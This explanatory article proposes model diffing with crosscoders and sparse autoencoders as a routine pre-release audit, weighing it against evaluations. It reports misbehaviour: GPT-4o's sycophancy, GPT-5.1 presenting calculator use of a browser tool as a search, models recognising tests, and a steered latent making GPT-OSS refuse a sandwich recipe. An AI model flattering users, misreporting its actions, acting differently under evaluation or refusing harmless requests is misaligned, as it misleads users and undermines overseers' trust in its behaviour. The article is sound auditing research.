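# Model diffing as a routine audit step before new frontier models are released

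## What is being proposed, and why evaluations alone may not be enough

Model diffing means comparing two versions of an AI model to find out what training changed. Some methods compare the numbers that the two models compute internally while they process text. Others need only the models' written answers. Under the proposal, a laboratory would routinely compare each new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, with its predecessor, and people would review what changed before the new model is released.

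The idea is recent. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described an early version at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and asked readers to treat it like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presented a more general tool and described it as particularly useful for monitoring models as developers update them, but did not call for a diff before every release. Work on fairness audits offers a reason to repeat the check each time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that audit evidence expires whenever a provider changes the model, so organisations that rely on the model should start a new audit when they see signs of such a change.

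### Checkpoints, activations and latents

A language model's weights are billions of numbers that determine how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is after a given text. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns that text predictor into an assistant or agent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Throughout training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

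Auditors can diff a new model against an earlier checkpoint of the same model or against the model that users have now. A diff against the pretrained checkpoint covers everything post-training changed, most of it intended and much of it familiar from the last release, whereas a diff against the last release covers what will be new to users.

When a model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called activations. A single number seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a model fits in more directions than there are numbers in the list by letting them overlap slightly. A latent is one such direction as learned by a separate program. Many papers call it a "feature".

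The program that learns latents is usually a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites one model's activations as a sum of a few latents from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ constant + (strength of latent 1 × its direction) + (strength of latent 2 × its direction) + …

Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty that grows with the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero for any given token.

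A toy example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model has three numbers per token, the constant is zero, and the dictionary holds five latents. One of them is active on flattery and has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Another is active on French text and has the direction (0, 0, 1). On a compliment in French, the model computes the activation (3.1, 4.0, 1.9), and the autoencoder rewrites it as

5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3.0, 4.0, 2.0)

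with the other three latents at zero. A remainder of (0.1, 0, −0.1) stays outside the description. Now the updated model reads the same compliment and computes (4.9, 6.4, 2.0). The nearest sum is 8 times the flattery direction plus 2 times the French one. A reviewer comparing the two would see that flattery rose from 5 to 8 while French stayed where it was. (This assumes that one dictionary fits both models, which is the problem that crosscoders, sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once, try to solve.)

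Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token.

Researchers name a latent by guessing what it represents from the texts that activate it. They check the guess by steering, which means strengthening or suppressing the latent while the model runs to see how its output changes. When Templeton and colleagues held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. In a case closer to auditing, Anthropic researchers found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. When they suppressed it, the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre,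 which it ordinarily refuses to do.

### The comparison with software, and where it breaks

Programmers have had diff tools for decades. When an update changes fifty lines of a million-line program, the tool shows the reviewer those fifty lines, so the reviewer doesn't have to reread the whole program. Anthropic bases its case for model diffing on this comparison. It argues that a new model is too big to audit from scratch, so people should look at what is different.

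There is decent reason to expect the changes made by fine-tuning to be easier to understand than the whole model. Fine-tuning typically takes a small fraction of the computing that pretraining takes, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) hypothesises that it therefore mostly reweights behaviours the model already had. The argument is weaker for a release that rests on a new pretraining run or architecture, where much more may differ.

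Unlike a model diff, a code diff is complete and exact. Applying it to the old file reproduces the new one character for character. Two neural networks of the same shape also have an exact diff, which is one set of weights subtracted from the other, but nobody can read it because it consists of billions of small unlabelled numbers. Networks of different shapes can't be subtracted this way. Model diffing replaces the exact difference with a readable estimate, which loses some of the information.

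How much is lost depends on the method, and some of the measured losses are large. Templeton and colleagues, who studied a single model rather than comparing two, report that their autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations. Even in their largest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude could list all of them when asked.

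*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) gives the most informative measurements of how much of the behavioural difference between two models a diff captures. It compares the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The researchers took the pretrained model's activations, added the change that the diff described, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the output came to that of the real chat model. Adding the change described by a crosscoder closed 60% of the gap. Adding the part that the crosscoder failed to describe instead also closed 60% (the two overlap, so they need not add up to 100). A sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations closed 88%.

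The same researchers also found the opposite error. Their first crosscoder produced thousands of latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most were in both models. They traced the fault to the sparsity penalty and largely fixed it. Still, reading a model diff is roughly like using a code comparison tool that marks unchanged lines as new and misses some changed ones, which a programmer would not accept.

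Like a software diff, a model diff can direct a reviewer's attention, but it can't guarantee that the reviewer has seen every change. A programmer who has read all fifty changed lines knows that no others changed, whereas a model may have changed in ways that none of the flagged latents capture.

### Why a test suite finds what its authors thought of

An evaluation consists of a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers, both chosen by its designers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluations therefore detect only what they were built to measure. In a harmless example from the paper, the researchers sent 1,000 real user prompts to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable release and a later preview, and had automated methods describe how the answers differed. The methods found that the preview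 used tables much more often, and a manual check confirmed an increase from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%. Google had not documented the change, and nobody had to suspect it beforehand to find it.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, points out that training can produce unwanted behaviour that appears only in specific circumstances, so standard evaluations often miss it and users encounter it after deployment. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, and the model labelled almost 100% of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

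A diff is not the only remedy, because evaluations have also improved. The same OpenAI post describes a method that takes recent conversations with a deployed model, removes the last answer from each and has the candidate model write a new one. Graders then check the new answers for misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method's forecasts on a series of GPT-5 releases. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble before. The method would also have exposed GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking" before release. The model had a habit of using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, and no existing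 test covered this new behaviour.

The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and its forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It is also designed to find misbehaviour, so it misses changes that no grader would recognise as bad. Even so, anyone proposing to add diffing in late 2026 has to show that it improves on replayed traffic as well as on a fixed list of benchmarks.

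### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Advocates of diffing most often cite an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). This behavior is usually called sycophancy, which means pleasing the user at the expense of honest or useful answers.

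OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. In the second, on 2 May, it explained that it had combined several training changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Diffing each change separately might therefore have shown little, since only the combined model had the problem.

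OpenAI acknowledges that its checks before launch gave mixed signals. Its standing evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The company decided to launch the new version based on these results.

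By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In a June 2025 post, Dumas and colleagues asked whether a diff could have prevented the problem with GPT-4o and answered "Maybe". Anthropic's post about its own diffing tool says the tool might have flagged the change in time for developers to act. The paper behind Anthropic's post, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), says a diff "could have hypothetically flagged" it. Nobody has tested the claim. Outsiders do not have the weights of the two GPT-4o versions, and Anthropic's researchers ran their tool on four open models, the largest of them GPT-OSS-20B, but had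 not yet applied it to a frontier model.

The incident is also imperfect evidence for model diffing. Sycophancy was a known risk that OpenAI's staff had discussed for a while, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. But OpenAI had no test for it. The company set about adding one after the rollback, which was surely less work than building a diffing pipeline. Detection was also only part of the failure, because people did notice something and the company overruled them. A diff might have helped there, since a reviewer who can report that the flattery latent is up by half has a stronger case than a tester with a vague unease, but this is a guess about how people at a company would have behaved.

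There is also a technical reason to doubt that a diff would have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that in most of the model families it measured, sycophancy was present before post-training, and later stages increased or decreased it. If GPT-4o was similar, the April update strengthened an existing tendency. Anthropic's tool, however, concentrates on latents that exist in only one of the two models being compared. Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred a sycophancy direction from Meta's Llama to Qwen through latents the two models share, and it had much the same effect in both, which suggests that sycophancy is among the features models have in common. A reviewer who read only the list of exclusive latents could well have missed the change in GPT-4o. To reveal it, the diff would have had to report that a shared latent had grown stronger.

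The same study gives some support for using the predecessor as a guide. The researchers tried to identify the 20% of test items on which the finished Tülu-3 70B, an openly released model, gave way most under pressure from a user. A list from the model's own preceding checkpoint had a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for a list from a sibling model that shared its pretraining but not its post-training. The result concerns where to focus testing and does not involve latents, so it supports the GPT-4o claim only indirectly.

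Whether laboratories should diff models before every release depends mostly on practical questions. Diffing a frontier model takes computing and engineers' time, and how much is uncertain. Anthropic says that a single diff can surface thousands of latents, of which only a small fraction may matter, so someone has to spend an unknown number of hours narrowing the list. Some of the alarms will be false, and few people have measured how often this happens. Diffing is also only worth the effort if it catches harmful changes that good evaluations would miss.

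## Training a crosscoder on the old and the new model

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. This avoids training a separate sparse autoencoder on each model and then matching their latents. Such matching is unreliable because training starts from random weights, so even two dictionaries learned from the same model divide up its activations somewhat differently. When a latent in the new model's dictionary has no match in the old model's, a reviewer can't tell whether the model changed or the dictionaries differ only because of their random starting weights.

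### The procedure

First, both models process the same large sample of existing text, without generating any. Since the input is identical, any difference in the activations comes from the models.

Second, the auditor records the numbers each model computes for every token at one layer, usually in the residual stream about halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its result. If one model's numbers are generally larger, its errors will dominate the training, so the auditor rescales both sets to a similar size.

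Third comes the training. The encoder, the half of the crosscoder that reads activations, takes both models' activations for a token and computes one strength for each latent:

strengthᵢ = max(0, old encoderᵢ · old activation + new encoderᵢ · new activation + constantᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the two activations separately. Each latent has two decoder vectors, one per model, and the same strength multiplies both:

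old reconstruction = constant + Σᵢ strengthᵢ × old vectorᵢ

new reconstruction = constant + Σᵢ strengthᵢ × new vectorᵢ

Because the strength is common to both lines, nearly everything the crosscoder captures of the difference between the models has to end up in the vectors. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all tokens, where double bars stand for the length (or norm) of a vector:

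loss = ‖old activation − old reconstruction‖² + ‖new activation − new reconstruction‖² + λ × Σᵢ strengthᵢ × (‖old vectorᵢ‖ + ‖new vectorᵢ‖)

The first two terms penalize reconstruction error. The last is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. It includes the vectors' lengths because otherwise halving every strength and doubling every vector would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

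The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two vectors, and this choice affects whether the crosscoder finds exclusive latents. Suppose the penalty instead treated the two vectors as a single long one. A latent with a vector of length 1 in each model would then have a penalty of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 instead of 2, while a latent with a vector of length 1 in only one model would still have a penalty of 1. The penalty would be about 30% smaller for one shared latent than for two exclusive ones. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this version produces no exclusive latents.

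### Comparing each latent's two vectors

In the fourth step, the auditor computes the relative decoder norm of every latent:

relative norm = ‖new vector‖ / (‖old vector‖ + ‖new vector‖)

A value near 0.5 means that the latent contributes equally to both models, a value near 1 that only the new model uses it, and a value near 0 that only the old one does. The auditor also computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Three invented latents, in models with three numbers per token, show what the two measures catch:

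| Latent | Old vector | New vector | Relative norm | Cosine | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 / 2 = 0.5 | 1 | shared |
| Refusing a request | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1 / 2 = 0.5 | 0.6 | shifted |
| Calling a tool | (0.05, 0, 0) | (0, 0.57, 0.76) | 0.95 / 1 = 0.95 | 0 | exclusive to the new model |

The refusal latent's vectors in the two models have about the same norm, but the angle between them shows that the new model represents refusal in a different direction. Relative norm alone would miss this change, which may mean that the new model connects refusal to other things. The angle is not very informative for the tool latent, because its vector in the old model is close to zero.

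Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its pretrained base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents exclusive to each model. Some latents exclusive to the pretrained model represented conversations at odds with the kind Claude is trained to have. The researchers admit that they picked their examples and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. Almost all the shared latents pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the agreement was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had put an old concept to a new use in these cases, but they did not investigate further. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reproduced the core results on the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma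 2 2B.

The cutoffs between exclusive and shared latents are conventions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used relative norms of 0.95 and 0.05, while Jiralerspong and Bricken used 0.8 and 0.2 in an experiment with artificial data. In the earlier example, the flattery latent's strength rose from 5 to 8 on the same compliment. A crosscoder has only one strength per token for both models. If that strength is 5, the old vector has length 1, the new one has length 1.6, and the relative norm is 1.6 / 2.6, or about 0.62. The flattery latent would count as shared under both conventions, so the auditor has to check the whole range of relative norms, not only its ends.

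Real sycophancy might not have its own latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a direction for sycophancy in Llama with all 131,072 latents in one of their dictionaries. The closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.38, and its label concerned first-person pronouns and the emotional language of narcissists. If so, a rise in sycophancy could show up as small changes in ten or twenty latents, none of them alarming on its own.

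### Why training favours shared latents

Suppose a latent reduces the squared error by 10 in each model it helps to reconstruct and adds 4 per model to the sparsity penalty. A shared latent then lowers the total loss by 12 (20 less error, 8 more penalty), while an exclusive latent lowers it by 6 (10 less error, 4 more penalty). A dictionary with room for every concept would include both, but all dictionaries for real language models are far smaller, so training fills them with shared latents first.

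Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who made this argument, also explained that a crosscoder learns an exclusive latent only if it reduces the error on a great many tokens, which it can do most easily by combining several unrelated concepts. In Anthropic's models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to texts with nothing in common. In experiments on artificial data, the effect appeared when 1,024 latents had to cover 700 true concepts and vanished when 4,096 latents had to cover 450.

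Anthropic compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that translates every word, even those with no exact equivalent. Such a dictionary would translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so an editor looking for words that English lacks would miss it.

Many newer crosscoders replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of latents active per token across a batch and sets the rest to zero. This removes most of the spurious exclusive latents that the penalty caused. Training still favors shared latents, because a shared latent takes up only one of the active places but reduces the error in both models.

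Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried a partial remedy. They forced about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents to have the same vector in both models, and reduced the penalty on these latents to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal level. These shared latents captured much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive latents then mixed fewer concepts and were easier to interpret.

### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

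Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), published in February 2026, divides the dictionary before training into one part for each model and a third, by far the largest, for both. In an audit, the two models would be the predecessor and the new release. A latent in the new release's part has no connection to the predecessor, so its relative norm is exactly 1, which practically never happens in a standard crosscoder.

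The loss changes accordingly:

loss = ‖old activation − reconstruction from old-only and shared latents‖² + ‖new activation − reconstruction from new-only and shared latents‖² + 0.03 × auxiliary term

The auxiliary term revives dead latents, which have stayed at zero for 10 million tokens, by training them on the error that the active latents leave. BatchTopK enforces sparsity. Errors in the old model's reconstruction don't affect a new-only latent, so nothing pushes it to become shared.

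A drawback of the DFC is that the auditor decides in advance how many exclusive latents there will be, and training fills those places whether or not the models differ that much. The number of exclusive latents therefore doesn't indicate how much changed, whereas with a standard crosscoder it is at least a rough sign.

For their main experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken used 131,072 latents and reserved 5% of them, about 6,550, for each model. They trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. They allowed an average of 1,000 active latents per token at first and lowered this to 200 over the first 5,000 of 100,000 steps, so that latents could form before the limit took full effect. They also excluded activations whose norm was more than twice the median, since Qwen produced some with up to ten times the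 median norm, mostly on the first token of a text. The partition did not worsen reconstruction, as both the DFC and a standard crosscoder explained 81.7% of the variance.

#### The test on artificial data

Nobody has a list of the concepts that are exclusive to Llama or Qwen, so Jiralerspong and Bricken invented 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and assigned 102 of them to only one of two imaginary models. For each data point, they switched on a few concepts and added their directions. They applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's directions to imitate a network with a different internal layout. Then they trained a standard crosscoder, a DFC and a version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design on 800 million pairs, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They counted a concept as recovered if any latent's vector had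 a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the other two designs, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case with real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC. However, the DFC usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts classified as exclusive or latents that matched no concept.

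Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, because missing a danger is worse than making an unnecessary check. That is reasonable if someone has time to do the checks. The artificial setting is also easier than a real release, because every concept in it is either fully shared by the two models or fully exclusive to one, and none merely grows stronger.

#### The exclusivity score

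Real models come with no record of which latents are exclusive to one model, so the researchers estimated exclusivity by steering. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's vector. They then steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the effect did not carry over to the second model.

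Jiralerspong and Bricken sampled 500 latents per group and kept those that were interpretable and had a clear effect. The scores of the DFC's exclusive latents were heavily skewed towards 5. For a standard crosscoder, they took the 500 latents with the most extreme relative norms in each model. The scores of these latents formed two clusters, one at the bottom of the scale.

A score of 5 is weaker evidence of exclusivity than it sounds. The latents with perfect scores include one for descriptions of hiking trails in Llama and one for the Django web framework in Qwen, though both models presumably contain plenty of information about both subjects. In one published example, a latent made Llama produce rambling text about floating islands, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The judge rated the two as completely different, but a poor translation would produce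 the same result. Jiralerspong and Bricken call the score a proxy. They also point out that exclusivity concerns the representation, not the idea. Qwen has a direction for Communist Party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but that doesn't mean Llama lacks the concept.

### What the DFC found, and how often

The comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B produced Qwen's Communist Party latent, described earlier, and narrower ones for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and China's lending abroad. It also produced a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Across 30 prompts, strengthening this latent made Llama's output increasingly assert American superiority while remaining coherent. The same steering had little effect on Qwen.

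The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model again had a Communist Party latent. GPT-OSS had one latent that makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying the copyright latent made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When the latent was suppressed, the model attempted song lyrics that it normally withholds, though it mostly made them up.

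Earlier work on censorship in Chinese models had led the researchers to expect the political latents, but they had not known about the copyright difference. The claim that a DFC can reveal something nobody was looking for therefore rests largely on this one latent, and a few requests for song lyrics would probably have exposed the same difference.

In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, 9,262 of about 13,100 exclusive latents were active and interpretable. Claude flagged 602 of these as worth a closer look. Most of those concerned general topics such as violence, sexual content or hacking, and often had a close counterpart on the other model's list.

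Repeat runs gave uneven results. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Llama–Qwen DFC with exclusive parts of 1% and 3% as well, and three times with 5%:

| Exclusive latent | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| American exceptionalism | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | no | no | yes | 2 |
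| Hong Kong | no | no | no | 2 |
| Taiwan | no | no | no | 2 |
| Falun Gong; origins of COVID-19; South China Sea; Native Americans; conservative rhetoric | no | no | no | 1 each |

Anthropic describes the findings as "reasonably consistent", citing the first two rows, where all five DFC runs found the party latent and four of the five found American exceptionalism. The rest of the table is less reassuring. Of the ten subjects that at least one of the 5% runs found, the first run found nine, the second three and the third four. The first run may have found more because the researchers studied it most closely. An auditor with only the second run would have reported nothing exclusive to Llama. The standard crosscoder found the party latent, but 1,897 others had more extreme relative norms, so few reviewers would reach it.

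A laboratory that relied on the DFC would therefore have to train it several times and pool the results, even for models of this size. There is no evidence for frontier models, because no laboratory seems to have published such a comparison as of early October 2026. Other researchers have used the design for different purposes. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) trained 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders to study how reinforcement learning teaches a model to use tools. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applied the partition to two image models, DINO and CLIP. Most of what the crosscoder recovered from DINO was in the DINO-only part, but only a third of what it recovered from CLIP was in the CLIP-only part. The researchers could not tell whether CLIP has less that is unique to it or is just harder to capture. The exclusive list may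 therefore be fuller for one model than for the other for reasons unrelated to how much each has changed.

### Choosing the layer, the width and the text

Most diffs use a single layer near the middle of the model. When Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model, most latents were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, some gradually and some abruptly. A middle layer will therefore show many concepts but can miss those that exist only near the input or the output.

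For now, separate crosscoders at a few layers look like a safer choice than a single crosscoder covering every layer. Lindsey and colleagues needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss with a single crosscoder as with separate autoencoders. *fmxcoders* (2026) tested how well latents detect known properties of a text. On the three larger of its four models, standard cross-layer crosscoders mostly scored 10 to 30 points lower than autoencoders trained layer by layer, on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall. A redesigned crosscoder beat the autoencoders in 22 of 24 cases, but it was tested across layers within a single model, not across two models.

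A wider dictionary reduces the crowding that hurts exclusive latents and separates finer concepts, but it takes more computing and produces more latents to read. In a DFC, the size of the exclusive parts also matters, since only the 5% runs found the latents for Taiwan and Hong Kong. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) offers a usable minimum standard. It accepts a combination of width and sparsity only if the crosscoder explains more than 75% of the variance in both models with at most 250 active latents. It also sets new cut-offs between shared and exclusive latents for every run, which suits a one-off study. A laboratory that diffs each release would need fixed cut-offs to compare one release's list with the next.

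A crosscoder can learn latents only for concepts that the sample text activates. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues removed the chat transcripts from their sample, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%. Jiralerspong and Bricken's mixture of web pages and chats was sensible for chat models, but for a model that spends hours writing code and operating a computer, the auditor would also need records of that work. Like an ordinary test suite, a diff can reveal a bad habit that depends on a rare trigger only if the sample includes the trigger.

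### Choosing the predecessor

Auditors would like to compare a new model with the closest possible predecessor, so that little has changed, but crosscoders have trouble with closely related models. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that in preliminary comparisons of a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version, the DFC produced "mirror features", similar latents that appear on both exclusive lists. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen the same symmetry in standard crosscoders and could not fully explain it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for differences between closely related models.

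When the old and new models are very similar, the list of exclusive latents may be empty. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a common kind of post-training in which a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. They trained crosscoders on three models at once: the student before this training, the student after it, and the teacher. The student had 1.5 billion parameters, and they repeated the experiment with three teachers. No latent belonged mainly to the trained student, and its decoder vectors were nearly the same as those of the student before training.

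The student had still changed. With one of the teachers, a latent for the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model starts expressing doubt about its reasoning, was active 35% less often after training, while a latent for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42% more often. A standard crosscoder can't show this because it computes a single activation strength for each latent from all the models together, so it doesn't reveal which model activated the latent.

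Yu and colleagues solve this with a "swap readout". They feed one student's activations into both student inputs of the trained crosscoder, record which latents are active, and then do the same with the other student. Feeding each student only into its own input would not work, because the two students' activations differed by just 7–12%, too little for training to determine how their encoders should differ. The readout also works for checkpoints that the crosscoder was not trained on, which would be convenient for a laboratory that saves many of them.

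The changes in latent use affected accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers gave a student some preliminary training on the teacher's answers, measured how this shifted its use of the latents, and added the same shift to the activations of a student that had skipped this training. The second student's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student that had received the training. Applying the shift to randomly shuffled latents did not help.

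These are small models trained on mathematics, and Yu and colleagues note that other kinds of fine-tuning do create exclusive latents. Still, when the predecessor is a recent checkpoint, an auditor should ask for a list of latents that the new model uses more or less often, and treat the exclusive list as a supplement. A comparison with the pretrained model is more likely to yield exclusive latents, though mostly for changes that post-training was meant to make. Any shared dictionary may also miss some subtle changes. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) argues that a shared dictionary can average away small rotations of a latent, and that separate but aligned dictionaries for each training stage would show them.

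If the new model has a different architecture or comes from a fresh pretraining run, nearly every step becomes harder. The models may split text into different tokens, so that "1989" is one token for the first and "198" and "9" for the second. Jiralerspong and Bricken widen the window of tokens until both models' windows cover the same text, then keep only the last token's activation. This worked for about 99% of 1,000 sample texts and failed mostly on chats with unusual characters. The auditor also has to guess which layers correspond. When Lindsey and colleagues compared models of three sizes, the middle layers of the smallest showed a different pattern from those of the two larger ones. The three clear groups of relative norms can also disappear. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a conventional model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only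 part of its network for each token, after pretraining each from scratch. It found no clear division into shared and exclusive latents, and concluded that the standard loss overstates how much such models share. The DFC forces a division, but some of the latents it labels exclusive may reflect only a different internal arrangement of the same behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect this happened with Llama and Qwen, which refused harmful requests in similar ways even where the relevant latents were labelled exclusive to one model.

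## Cheaper comparisons that need no new crosscoder

Training a crosscoder, perhaps several times, is the laborious part of the comparison. Auditors can avoid it by applying an existing autoencoder to both models' activations, comparing the scores the models give to possible next tokens, or comparing the models' written answers. Reading activations requires access to the models' internals, but outsiders can compare answers as long as they can send prompts to both models.

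### Reading both models with one autoencoder

Suppose a laboratory already has a sparse autoencoder trained on the predecessor. The auditor runs the predecessor and the new model over the same texts, feeds both sets of activations to the autoencoder without retraining it, and averages the strength of each latent over all tokens. The auditor then computes

change in latentᵢ = average strengthᵢ in the new model − average strengthᵢ in the old model

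and reads the list from the largest changes down. Each model has its own strengths here, so a latent that has merely grown stronger shows up directly. The flattery latent from the earlier example would be near the top, and the same simple subtraction might have been a better way to find the change in GPT-4o than a list of exclusive latents.

The subtraction is only meaningful if the autoencoder describes the new model about as well as the old one. The auditor can check this by comparing the reconstruction error and the sparsity (the average number of latents active per token), which should be roughly the same for both models. If the error rises, the autoencoder's latents miss part of what the new model computes, and a concept the model has just learned may have no latent. If many more latents are active, the autoencoder may be reconstructing unfamiliar activations from latents that don't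 fit them well, and the ranking will then reflect the autoencoder's failure as well as the model's change. There doesn't seem to be an agreed limit for either number.

Fine-tuning can disturb the latents quickly. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google chat model, on four separate tasks, using 2,000 training examples for three of them and 50 for the fourth. Chopra compared each copy with the original on held-out examples, using Google's published autoencoders for the original model. The table gives cosine similarities after training, with latents taken from the widest autoencoder, which has 262,144.

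| Task | Raw activations, late layer | Latents, early layer | Latents, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools (50 examples) | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Much of the drift came early. On logical inference, the late-layer latents had fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples, and they fell further at every later measurement.

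Raw activations can stay very similar while the latents diverge. Suppose the old model computes (10, 1, 0) and the new one computes (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity of these activations is 100/101, or about 0.99. Now suppose the autoencoder subtracts a constant of (10, 0, 0) and has one latent along the second axis and one along the third. The latents' strengths go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0. The shared 10 dominates the raw comparison, but the autoencoder subtracts it before computing the latents.

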